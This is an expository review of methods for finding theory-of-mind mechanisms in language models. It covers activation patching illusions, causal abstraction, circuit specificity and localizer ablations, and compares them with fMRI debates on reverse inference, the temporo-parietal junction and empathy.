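In a hypothetical layer with two activations, the first is +1 if Noor missed the swap and −1 if she saw it, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 in both stories, but later layers would produce "oat milk" if it were positive. The activations are therefore (1, 0) when she misses the swap and (−1, 0) when she sees it.

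Patching only the first number doesn't change the answer, because the later layers ignore that number. Patching only the second doesn't either, because it replaces 0 with 0. But along the diagonal direction, *v* = (0.71, 0.71), the two stories differ by 1.41, so the patch adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0) and produces (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the model answers "oat milk", as it would if Noor had missed the swap. The stories differ only in the first number, and the patch turns that difference into a change in the second, which determines the answer. No ordinary story connects the two numbers in this way, so the result could mislead the researcher into thinking that this direction stores Noor's belief.

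A training procedure that rewards effects on the output can easily find such a direction. Makelov and colleagues found one in GPT-2, in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to indirect object identification, and another in a task about recalling facts. They don't think this discredits patching. Elsewhere in GPT-2, they found a direction for the same information about the names, and further experiments supported it. To detect the problem, they remove the part of *v* that has no effect on the next step of the computation and patch along what is left. In the example, only the second number remains, and the effect disappears.

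*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to the word "illusion". It describes such results as ordinary discoveries about information that many units share, and argues that the test also rejects good directions. In its example, a network with three hidden units copies its input. Units 1 and 3 hold the input, unit 2 holds 0, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 3 carries the signal. Patching unit 3 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5, as it should. After the test removes the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch gives only 1.8.

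That number comes from using the remaining direction, which has a length of about 0.45, in a patching formula that requires a length of one. When the direction is rescaled to length one, the patch gives 5 again, although a footnote in the reply predicts an even larger loss. But patching along the direction that Makelov and colleagues had offered as the misleading one in this network also gives 5. The test doesn't distinguish the two directions here, so the example exposes a weakness in the test, though not quite the one that Wu and colleagues describe.

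Their objection to the experimental evidence is stronger. In the disputed layers of GPT-2, the suspicious directions hardly ever changed which name the model chose. Interchange intervention accuracy there was between 0.0% and 4.2%, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the sentences, and their own earlier work on another model had reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the scores of the two names moved, which can show a large effect even if the model still chooses the same name.

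Whether a direction should be called "belief" depends less on whether "illusion" is the right word than on whether the pathway operates without intervention, which a successful patch does not show.

### When the map does the work

Causal abstraction also needs a map that translates between activations and the variables of the high-level model. Most studies use a linear map, which can rotate the activations and select directions but do little else, though the definition doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, for any neural network and any algorithm, some map will match the two. The method would then attribute the algorithm for tracking Noor's belief even to a network with random weights.

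Informally, a sufficiently flexible map can decode the whole story from the activations, compute whether Noor saw the swap, change that one value, and select activations that make the later layers produce the predicted answer. The map then does the computation that the researchers attribute to the network. Hewitt and Liang had the same worry about probes with many adjustable weights.

Using a linear map prevents most of this, but it requires assuming that networks store such variables along straight directions. If the assumption is false, a linear map can miss a variable that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy. A high interchange score is therefore evidence for an algorithm only if there is also reason to think that the network encodes information in the way the map requires.

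### Is there one circuit to find?

Researchers who study a capacity often look for its circuit, a set of connected components that carries out the computation. Four studies from 2026 examined whether a circuit is unique, whether it depends on the method used to find it, whether it serves only its own task, and whether it recurs in other models. They used tasks much simpler than reasoning about beliefs.

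Chen and colleagues repeatedly searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify the indirect object, penalizing the reuse of connections from circuits already found. Each circuit had to work with all other connections set to zero. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 of the roughly 32,500 connections, both reached 100% accuracy but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Random sets of the same sizes would share even fewer, about 46. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

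They concluded that GPT-2 has many circuits for the task and no common core. The 11 connections make this conclusion less certain, because 20 random sets of this size would share no connections, and the 11 alone reached over 90%. The three connections described earlier reached 86.7% alone. When the researchers excluded all three, the search found no circuit for the whole task that exceeded 80%.

Chen and colleagues answer that the task is two tasks, one for sentences that begin with "Mary and John" and one for sentences that begin with "John and Mary". The search did find good circuits without the three connections for each order separately. So whether there is an indispensable core depends on whether the two orders count as one task. This difficulty is much greater for theory of mind, because psychologists don't agree on how many abilities it includes.

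Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero, and listed the ten most important heads in each. The lists had an overlap of 0.666 (shared heads divided by all heads on either list), which corresponds to eight of ten in common. But many heads had equal scores, and the program had broken ties by picking the lowest-numbered head. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, which corresponds to an average of about half a head in common. Most of the apparent agreement therefore came from the tie-breaking rule.

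The study also gives a good example of a specific effect. Some components appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in the circuits for single rules. Removing them from one model lowered its accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while its accuracy on single rules stayed at 99.5% or higher.

Such specificity seems to be unusual, at least for heads and layers. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the most important 10% of components, and defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples. They then removed each circuit and measured

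specificity gap = drop on a task after removing its own circuit − average drop on it after removing each other task's circuit

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 40 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 38 points on average, the gap is only 2 points and the name "addition circuit" is misleading. When the components were attention heads and MLP blocks (the units in each layer that process every position separately), the average gap was 0.7 points with one method of ranking importance and 5.4 with another. The circuits were still consistent, since a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a single example belonged to the task's circuit under the first method. Most also passed the usual test of necessity, because removing them lowered performance more than removing random components of the same number and type. But these components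 seem to have been necessary for almost everything the model did, not just for the task their circuit was named after.

Unlike the heads and blocks, circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task, with specificity gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But they mostly didn't recur across examples, as the heads and blocks did. The median overlap between an example's neurons and the task's circuit was about 4%. The two ranking methods' circuits for the same task also overlapped less (0.23) than the first method's circuits for two different tasks (0.56).

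Xu tested whether a kind of head that matters in one model matters in others. Earlier work on GPT-2 had named several kinds after their supposed roles in identifying the indirect object, and a researcher can recognise each kind by the words it attends to. Xu selected such heads in three models with about a billion active parameters, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points:

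| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to the previous word | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Heads that attend to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Accuracy before removal (%) | 90.4 | 87.8 | 58.6 |

Each model depended most on a different kind of head. In Pythia, the "name mover" heads, which attend to the correct name, did not help. Xu tested four tasks on three models and found no two combinations of task and model in which the same kind of head mattered most and to a similar degree.

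Xu tested Pythia on a task in which the model reads where two people live and then completes a sentence about one of them. Xu picked the five heads that attended most selectively to the correct city, and removing them raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of any text and less to the city. A researcher who named the heads after what they attend to would have named them after a task on which they lowered the model's accuracy.

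The random controls were also useful because they showed that nearly any damage to OLMo's first layer would have caused a large drop in performance on the task being tested. Removing five heads in that layer that seemed to continue sequences such as the days of the week lowered the score on that task by 80.5 points, but removing five random heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 on average.

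### What a causal claim has to specify

Two papers from 2026 argue that many such disputes arise because researchers leave their causal claims vague. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want every study to state its estimand (the exact quantity that would answer its question), the class of interventions its claim covers, and the set of rival explanations its evidence can't distinguish. For example, "Does this head track belief?" is too vague to specify an estimand. A researcher could instead ask, "How much does accuracy on stories of this form fall, on average, if we replace this head's output with its mean?"

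Joshi and colleagues sort claims with a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its lowest rung is association, which probes measure. The second is the effect of an intervention, which ablation, steering and patching measure. The third is the counterfactual, such as the claim that the model would have answered differently on this particular story without this head. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on the next. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the method supported. They say "could" because they judged claims by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

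Joshi and colleagues argue that testing a counterfactual in a network requires deciding what to hold fixed, even though a researcher can easily run the same story again without the head. If backup heads become active when the first head is removed, the two runs differ in more than one respect. "Without this head" could then mean with the backup heads active or with them held at their earlier values.

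Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, focus on the assumptions a result needs to support a causal conclusion. Activation patching, for instance, requires that the chosen components include every relevant pathway, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one, and that the score reflects the property of interest. They want researchers to list such assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it failed. A good score on a validation measure isn't enough, because the directions that Makelov and colleagues warned about can also produce the expected change in output.

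Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section on these assumptions, but their coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear. A smaller review searched the main text of ten papers and also found no such section, but it used a single coder and a hand-picked sample. The assumptions exist whether or not papers list them, so the argument doesn't depend on these counts.

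The last of the three assumptions matters most for psychological names, and no intervention can test it. In the earlier high-level model, *V* records whether the character saw the change. Suppose that swapping *V* between stories produces the predicted answer every time. *V* could also be named "the story contains no phrase such as 'did not notice'". If both descriptions are true of exactly the same stories in the dataset, every prediction stays the same and interchange intervention accuracy is still 100%. The experiment confirms that the network contains a variable with this causal role, but it supports both names equally well.

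Researchers need stories for which the two descriptions predict different results, such as one in which Noor is behind a closed door and the text never says what she noticed, or one about an outdated bus schedule that doesn't involve anyone's mind. More precise interventions on the original stories can't help, because both descriptions predict the same result for each intervention. Choosing new stories requires a view of what theory of mind includes and what else could produce the same answers. Researchers can show repeatedly that removing a head lowers a false-belief score by 25 points, but no intervention on the head can show whether that score measures theory of mind, because that depends on the test.

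## What did brain imaging learn about naming regions after mental functions?

Neuroscientists named parts of the human brain after theory of mind and empathy long before anyone looked for such parts in a language model. Their main tool is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The images are divided into voxels, each representing a block of tissue a few millimetres wide that contains a huge number of neurons. Researchers have people do two tasks and compare the signal in each voxel between them.

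If a region becomes more active when people read about a character's beliefs, researchers have learned something about that region. It is more problematic to find the region active in another task and conclude that people were thinking about beliefs there too. This is called reverse inference, and Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), complained of an "epidemic" of it, including in his own papers. One of his examples is a study of rats that found more activity in the striatum, a region that responds to rewards, when mothers suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding. But other things may also activate the striatum, which would make its activity weaker evidence of reward.

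### How much a region's activity tells

Let *M* mean that a mental process took place and *A* that the region was active. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the process after seeing the scan:

P(*M*|*A*) = P(*A*|*M*)P(*M*) / [P(*A*|*M*)P(*M*) + P(*A*|not *M*)P(not *M*)]

P(*M*) is the prior, the probability of the process before anyone looks at the scan, and it depends on the task. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the region is active in 80% of tasks that involve thinking about beliefs. If the region is also active in 40% of other tasks, the probability of the process given the activity is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 0.67. If that 40% is instead 10%, the probability is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or 0.89. Researchers could not distinguish these two regions by repeating the belief experiment, because the regions differ only in how often they are active during other tasks.

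If the prior is 0.1, the same two regions give posterior probabilities of 0.18 and 0.47. Researchers often use reverse inference to explain activity they didn't expect, and in those cases the prior is low.

Poldrack estimated how strongly activity in part of Broca's area, a left frontal region best known for its role in language, indicates language processing. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 comparisons from 749 papers. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that concerned language (19%) and in 199 of the other 2,353 (8%). If the prior probability of language processing is 0.5, activity in the region raises it to 0.69, which is weak evidence by the usual convention. Within the database, fewer than half of the comparisons in which the region was active concerned language.

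The size of a region also affected how strongly its activity indicated language processing. Activity in a cube 4 mm wide raised the odds of language processing by a factor of 4.5, compared with 1.7 for a cube 40 mm wide. Broca's area, as researchers usually draw it, has about the volume of a 28 mm cube.

### A region for theory of mind?

The best-known candidate for a theory-of-mind region lies at the temporo-parietal junction, above and behind the ear. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, had 25 adults read short stories in a brain scanner. Some stories described an action caused by a false belief, and others described a hidden physical process such as rusting. In 22 of the 25 people, voxels at the junction responded more to the belief stories.

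A second experiment added the false-photograph control. Seven people took part in both experiments, and the researchers used the first to locate the region in each person and the second to test it. The region's signal was 1.6% above rest for false beliefs and 0.7% above rest for outdated photographs. Descriptions of people's clothes and hair produced no more activity than descriptions of objects. So neither the presence of a person nor the need to handle an outdated representation explains the whole response. The paper's abstract states that the region does not respond to the photograph stories, but the signal for them was still 0.7% above rest.

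Saxe and Kanwisher had shown that the region responds less to several kinds of story that don't involve minds. Their only tests without stories had used photographs of people and objects.

Jason Mitchell's *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind* (2008) tested whether a region located with a belief task also responds to an attention task. Twenty people did the belief-and-photograph task and a simple attention task, in which an arrow pointed to one of two boxes and an asterisk then appeared. On a quarter of the trials, the asterisk appeared in the other box, so people had to redirect their attention. Mitchell located a belief region on the right side in 18 of them, and on average it was more active when the arrow had misled them. One possible objection is that the misled participants held a false belief about the asterisk. Mitchell replied that readers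 should then also form beliefs about the outdated photographs in the stories used as the control condition.

The attention effect was small, averaging 0.03 compared with 0.52 for the belief effect. The comparison is not quite fair, because the stories lasted much longer than the arrows and Mitchell had selected the voxels for their response to beliefs. But a region can fail a test of selectivity without responding equally to both tasks.

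Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, suspected that Mitchell's images had blurred two neighbouring regions together. They scanned 21 people using voxels about one fourteenth the volume of his. The strongest response to the misleading arrows was 6 to 10 mm above the strongest response to beliefs, a gap of only one or two voxels in Mitchell's images. They also reproduced his finding that the signal, averaged over the whole belief region, rose when the arrow misled people. They attributed this rise to activity spilling over from the neighbouring region.

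The best-known figure from Scholz and colleagues, an overlap of 2% between the attention and belief areas, is weaker evidence of separation than it sounds. The attention area had 16 voxels and the belief area 320, so the overlap could not have exceeded 5% even if the attention area had lain entirely inside the belief area. Seven of the 16 attention voxels did lie inside it. But when they adjusted the thresholds to make the areas similar in size (72 and 82 voxels), the overlap was still only 5%, which is much better evidence that the areas are separate. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* (2026) describes the same pattern in the lateral prefrontal cortex, where regions for theory of mind lie beside regions for cognitive control in individual people and blur together in group averages.

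Another reply addresses the possibility that the junction might respond to surprise, since false beliefs are often unexpected. In *What gets the attention of the temporo-parietal junction?*, Young, Dodell-Feder and Saxe (2010) gave 17 people ordinary and bizarre stories, some about minds (someone believes that watering the house plants will make them burst into flames) and some about things (tap water that tastes of milk chocolate). The region responded more to the stories about minds, and the researchers detected no difference between bizarre and ordinary ones. With 17 people they could have missed a small difference. They also used bizarre stories rather than misleading arrows, so their result is evidence against a more general attention theory than the one Mitchell tested.

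The false-photograph control already counts against that general theory. *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* points out that readers must turn their attention away from reality just as much to consider an old photograph as to consider a false belief. Attention alone therefore can't explain the difference between the two conditions.

Both sides may be partly right. In *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016) used five tasks, including ones with stories about beliefs, misleading arrows and word memory. One part of the right junction was active in all five, while others were active only for beliefs or only for a kind of attention. They analysed each task separately, mostly with different people, so the study gives weaker evidence of exactly where one part ends and the next begins. *Unveiling the Role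 of Theory of Mind* (2025) describes the debate as ongoing.

### Felt pain and observed pain

In 2004, Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 16 women whose partners sat beside the scanner. Signals on a screen showed whether a painful shock would go to the woman's hand or to her partner's. The anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex became active in both cases, while regions that process the location and physical quality of pain responded mainly to the woman's own pain. Singer and colleagues concluded that empathy involves the emotional part of pain but not the sensory part.

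They measured the overlap, but interpreting it as shared feeling is a reverse inference, and these regions are poorly suited to such inferences. *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts that researchers took activity in the anterior cingulate as a sign of mental conflict until they found that effort activates the same area without any conflict. In 2011, a newspaper article inferred from insula activity that people love their iPhones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to the paper that insula activity could reflect any of several processes.

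Averaging over a region hides the pattern of activity within it. Suppose a region has two voxels, with signals of (3, 1) when someone feels pain and (1, 3) when they watch someone else in pain. The average is 2 both times, so an ordinary analysis would show shared activation. But subtracting the second signal from the first gives 2 in one case and −2 in the other, so a classifier that uses this difference can distinguish the two every time.

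Anjali Krishnan and colleagues applied this idea to the whole brain in 2016. Volunteers felt painful heat and also looked at photographs of injured hands and feet. The researchers trained one pattern of brain activity to predict the intensity of felt pain and another to predict that of observed pain. Each pattern worked when tested on new people, but did no better than chance at predicting the other kind of pain. The pattern for observed pain relied largely on regions that researchers connect with thinking about other minds.

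This shows that a good measure of someone's own pain need not measure their response to another person's pain, though the two responses may still have something in common. In the two-voxel example, both signals contain (1, 1), which a classifier trained to tell them apart ignores. The conditions also differed in more than whose pain it was, because participants felt heat on their own skin but saw other people's injuries in photographs. Looking at a stranger's injured foot also tests empathy differently from knowing that your partner is about to get a shock.

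Also in 2016, Corrado Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues found activity patterns in the insula and cingulate that occurred both in response to a person's own pain and in response to someone else's. Some of these patterns also occurred in response to disgust and unfair treatment, so they may have more to do with unpleasantness than with pain. In 2015, Markus Rütgen and colleagues gave people a placebo painkiller, which reduced both their own pain and their empathy for another person's. A drug that blocks the body's opioids removed both effects. This intervention is better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap is, though a placebo that made everything less unpleasant could have similar effects on the ratings.

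### Double dissociation

Krishnan and colleagues found a double dissociation, in which one measure tracks A but not B and another tracks B but not A. The reasoning comes from research on brain damage. If a patient fails belief tasks but can still name pictures, belief tasks may just be harder and suffer first from any damage. If another patient passes belief tasks but can't name pictures, difficulty can't explain both results.

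Saxe and Kanwisher also claimed a dissociation. An area close to the temporoparietal junction responds to pictures of human bodies, but its response didn't differ between any of their stories. The left junction responded no differently to pictures of people than to pictures of objects. The right junction's response did differ somewhat (0.24% against 0.10%), which makes the dissociation less clean on the side that Mitchell later studied.

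A double dissociation shows that two tasks differ in some process, but not which one. The junction and the body area respond differently to minds and bodies, but also to words and pictures. Henson (2006) defended a related use of imaging, which he called forward inference. If one theory predicts that two tasks rely on the same processes and another predicts a difference, then qualitatively different patterns of brain activity favour the second theory. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* notes that this inference assumes the same process doesn't occur in different places in the two tasks. It adds that both theories may still be wrong.

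A double dissociation doesn't guarantee separate components either. In 1995, David Plaut damaged an artificial neural network that had learned to read words through their meanings. Damage to one part impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and damage to another did the opposite, even though the network had no separate components for abstract and concrete words and both parts helped it read both kinds.

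### The dead salmon

Researchers also have to establish that a region is active before they can name it after a function. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead Atlantic salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. They tested 8,064 voxels at a threshold of *p* < 0.001, at which about eight would pass by chance on average. Sixteen passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

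The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive at 5%, each voxel would need a p-value of at most 0.05 / 8,064, or about 0.000006. When Bennett and colleagues applied standard corrections, no active voxels remained. They also found that between a quarter and two fifths of the imaging papers in several journals had not corrected for multiple tests, and the salmon study helped make correction routine. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes later work showing that some widely used statistical procedures still produced too many false positives, and that different teams reached different results from the same data.

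Even if a living person had shown a properly corrected response to the photographs, no correction could have justified calling it "social emotion".

### Databases, and a different list of functions

The formula shows what researchers need to measure to justify a reverse inference. It doesn't support the conclusion some researchers drew from Poldrack's criticism, that every reverse inference is invalid. NeuroSynth, a 2011 project, automatically collects terms and brain coordinates from thousands of papers and estimates how likely a term is, given activity in a particular place. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* argues for decoding across many studies, because within one study a decoder may only recognise the task. In 2009, Poldrack and two colleagues trained a classifier on scans from eight tasks, and it identified which task a new person was doing about 80% of the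 time, compared with 13% by guessing.

Florian Hutzler argued in 2014 that researchers should compare a task with similar tasks, not with every task in a database. Suppose the region that is active in 40% of all other tasks is active in only 5% of story-reading tasks that don't involve beliefs. If someone is reading a story and the prior probability that they are thinking about beliefs is 0.5, activity in the region raises it to 0.94 instead of 0.67.

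All these methods rely on labels that researchers have already chosen. NeuroSynth counts the words researchers use, so if they habitually write "theory of mind" when they see activity at the junction, the database will show a strong connection between the two. BrainMap used categories such as "attention", "language" and "reasoning", and Poldrack doubted that such coarse categories match the way the mind is organised. He called for a cognitive ontology, a detailed, shared list of mental processes modelled on the one geneticists use for genes.

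Others want to revise the list of mental functions to fit the brain. If one region serves several functions that psychologists list separately, perhaps the list draws the boundaries between functions in the wrong places. Mitchell took his result to mean that reasoning about beliefs and responding to misleading arrows pose a common computational problem, which he did not specify. In *Re-evaluating the role of TPJ in attentional control*, Geng and Vossel (2013) proposed that "contextual updating" describes much of what the junction does. In *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*, Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021) found that activity in the left junction differed between stories in which someone chose to attend to an object and stories in which the object caught their attention. Thinking about other minds includes thinking about what they attend to,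 so the two names in this dispute partly overlap in meaning.

A broader name has the drawback of excluding less. Almost any task requires people to update something, so "contextual updating" is harder to refute than "belief attribution". A list of mental functions can also match the brain poorly for other reasons. Scholz and colleagues would say that Mitchell treated two regions as one. Kubit and Jack (2013), in *Rethinking the role of the rTPJ in attention and social cognition*, likewise argue that social thinking depends on a separate network, in tension with the one for focused attention. They reject the idea that evolution adapted an attention mechanism for social use.

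### What carries over to artificial networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists reverse inference as one of the problems that forced neuroscientists to re-examine their methods, and argues that AI researchers need to do the same. It describes the dead salmon problem as easier than non-identifiability because a statistical correction fixed it. It suggests using half-trained versions of the same network as baselines, in addition to random networks.

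AI researchers can directly measure P(*A*|not *M*), how often a component is active when the mental function isn't in use, by running a model on thousands of texts that have nothing to do with beliefs. If an attention head also responds to some of those texts, image blur can't be the explanation, as it could be in a brain scan. The choice of component still matters, as the size of the cube did for Broca's area. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of heads and blocks were hardly specific to their tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific.

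Databases are harder to transfer to neural networks. They work for brains because people's brains have roughly the same layout, so a coordinate from one study refers to roughly the same place in another. Head 12 in layer 10 of one model doesn't correspond to head 12 in layer 10 of a model trained separately. When Xu matched heads by what they attend to, different kinds of heads mattered in different models. Researchers therefore have to measure a component's selectivity again in each model.

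## Have theory-of-mind units been located in language models?

Several research groups have looked for theory-of-mind units in language models using the method that Saxe and Kanwisher used on people. They start with a localizer, here two matched sets of stories, one about beliefs and one that doesn't involve minds. They select the parts of the network that respond differently to the two sets, and can then switch those parts off to see which abilities get worse.

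### From brain scans to units

In these studies, a unit is one of the numbers in the list that each layer passes on. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 units. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model each story and record the activation of every unit.
2. Compare each unit's activations on the two sets of stories with a t-test.
3. Select the 1% of units with the highest scores (1,311 in this model).
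4. Set these units to zero, test the model again, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop after removing the same number of control units.

The score in the second step is

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

where *m* is the unit's mean activation on a set of stories, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of stories. Suppose a unit averages 0.8 on belief stories and 0.5 on the others, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on both. With 10 stories of each kind, *t* is 2.24. With 100 of each, it is 7.07.

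The third step always selects 1,311 units, even if none of them are related to beliefs. With 10 stories of each kind, about 1% of units would score above 2.55 by chance, so unrelated units could outrank the unit in the example and be selected instead. Only the fourth step can provide evidence that the selected units matter.

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the method to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2024). They started with a localizer for the brain's language regions, which compares sentences with lists of made-up words. Removing the units it selected badly impaired the models on language tests. Their theory-of-mind results were preliminary, came from a very small set of stories, and gave no strong evidence of a theory-of-mind network. The theory-of-mind contrast is harder because it compares two sets of ordinary English stories that differ only in what they are about.

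### Ten stories of each kind

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Their theory-of-mind localizer compared 10 false-belief stories with 10 false-photograph stories, all from brain-imaging research. A second localizer was meant to find an equivalent of the brain's "multiple demand" network, which becomes more active as tasks of many kinds get harder. It compared 100 addition and subtraction problems that used numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 that used numbers between 1 and 20.

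The researchers removed the top 1% of units from the 11 language models and tested the models on false-belief questions from three collections, ToMi, OpenToM and FanToM. Accuracy did not fall significantly more than when they removed random units, drawn 15 times for each model, or the "bottom" 1%. On all three collections, removing the units chosen by the arithmetic localizer reduced accuracy more than removing the theory-of-mind units.

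The bottom units that Jamaa and colleagues selected make a poor control. They have the lowest *t*-values, which are negative, so they responded more to the photograph stories than to the belief stories. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active units and were surprised that removing them did any damage. The same problem applies to arithmetic, where the bottom units were the ones that responded most to easy sums. Removing them lowered scores on a mathematics test more than removing the top units or random units did.

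The random units don't have this problem, so the main negative result still holds, although a comparison across 11 models could miss a small effect. The comparison between the two localizers is harder to interpret. The arithmetic localizer had ten times as many items, so it probably selected its units more reliably, and a model may need those units for almost any task. The study also doesn't report whether removing the theory-of-mind units harmed performance in mathematics.

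### Four larger localizers

*On Emergent Social World Models* used far more stories. It investigated whether language models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In one example, a man stuck in traffic on the way to a wedding sighs, "Great, we'll be early."

They first tested 48 models without removing anything, on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other (*r* = 0.68). Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than scores on two general language tests did. The format of the tests could explain part of this. Most of the theory-of-mind and pragmatics items are questions about a short story or conversation, whereas one language test involves choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair and the other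 involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers also predicted that models would be equally accurate on theory-of-mind and pragmatics datasets after adjusting for model size and type. The estimated difference was close to zero (−0.03), but its 95% interval ran from −0.74 to 0.67, so a large difference remains possible.

For the ablations, they used GPT-5 to write 1,400 items modelled on earlier brain-imaging experiments, 100 for each condition. These formed four localizers:

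- LatentBeliefs compares stories about false beliefs and desires with stories about outdated records, physical causes, and descriptions of people and things.
- CommunicativeIntent compares lies and irony with literal and meaningless remarks.
- GameBeliefs tells the same story about an economic game twice, and asks either what a player believes or how much money the player ends up with.
- MoralIntent compares knowingly harming someone else with accidentally harming oneself.

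They derived four more localizers by pooling these sets or by applying a stricter rule, which scores each unit by its lowest *t*-value across all pairs of target and control conditions. They then removed up to 1% of the units in each of 20 models and compared the damage with that from removing units that hardly distinguished the two sets of stories.

The researchers made six predictions. In the table, positive numbers are in the predicted direction, except in the fifth row, where the prediction was that there would be no drop:

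| Prediction | Estimate | 95% interval | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the selected units lowers theory-of-mind scores | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 | Yes |
| It lowers them more than removing control units does | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 | Yes |
| Removing the selected units lowers pragmatics scores | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 | Yes |
| It lowers them more than removing control units does | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 | Yes |
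| Removing the selected units does not lower general language scores | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 | No drop detected |
| It lowers pragmatics scores more than general language scores | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 | No |

The estimates are differences in log-odds. A drop of 0.25 would take a model that answers 70% of theory-of-mind questions correctly down to about 64.5%. Removing the control units would lower it to about 65.9%. So removing units that the localizers had not selected did roughly three quarters as much damage as removing the ones they had.

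Whether these units can be called specialised depends on the last two rows. The best estimate is that general language scores fell too, but only two tests measured them, so the interval is wide and includes zero. That isn't evidence that removing the units has no effect on general language. The failed prediction reflects the same problem, because the data can't establish that removing the units hurt pragmatics more than it hurt language in general.

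Only three of the eight localizers selected units whose removal damaged theory-of-mind scores more than removing control units did: GameBeliefs (0.49) and the two versions of LatentBeliefs (0.27 and 0.14). For the other five, including the one that pooled all four sets, the estimated difference was slightly negative. Leaving out GameBeliefs lowers the average estimate from about 0.07 to 0.01, and lowers the average for pragmatics by the same amount.

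GameBeliefs is also the only localizer whose units clearly mattered for general language (0.36, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.64). Its design may have selected units for an irrelevant reason. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch shows him an offer of 1 euro, and he rejects it. The model must complete either "Ben evidently believes that" or "Ben will now have". The story is identical in both conditions, which controls very well for its content. But the researchers recorded activations just before the answer, when the model was about to produce a statement about Nora in one condition and a sum of money in the other. A unit could distinguish the conditions because it helps prepare different kinds of phrase.

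The researchers also gave 13 of the models a task with no people in it. The model reads what several boxes contain, then completes a sentence about one of them. For most localizers, including LatentBeliefs and GameBeliefs, removing the selected units had its largest effect on this task. The effect on analogies was smaller. The researchers suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics both rely on keeping track of things and their states. That is plausible, but "theory-of-mind units" is a poor name for units that matter at least as much for working out what a box contains as for working out what Tom believes about his keys.

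### Why the results differ

The most obvious reason *On Emergent Social World Models* found an effect and Jamaa and colleagues didn't is that it used ten times as many stories per condition, but the studies also selected units differently. Jamaa and colleagues took the units with the highest *t*-values. *On Emergent Social World Models* took those with *t*-values furthest from zero in either direction, so its theory-of-mind network included units that responded much more to the control stories. Jamaa and colleagues had used such units as their "bottom" control.

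The later study's controls were probably also weaker. Its control units hardly distinguish one story from another, so they may contribute little to answering questions about stories in general, whereas a random selection would include some units that contribute a lot.

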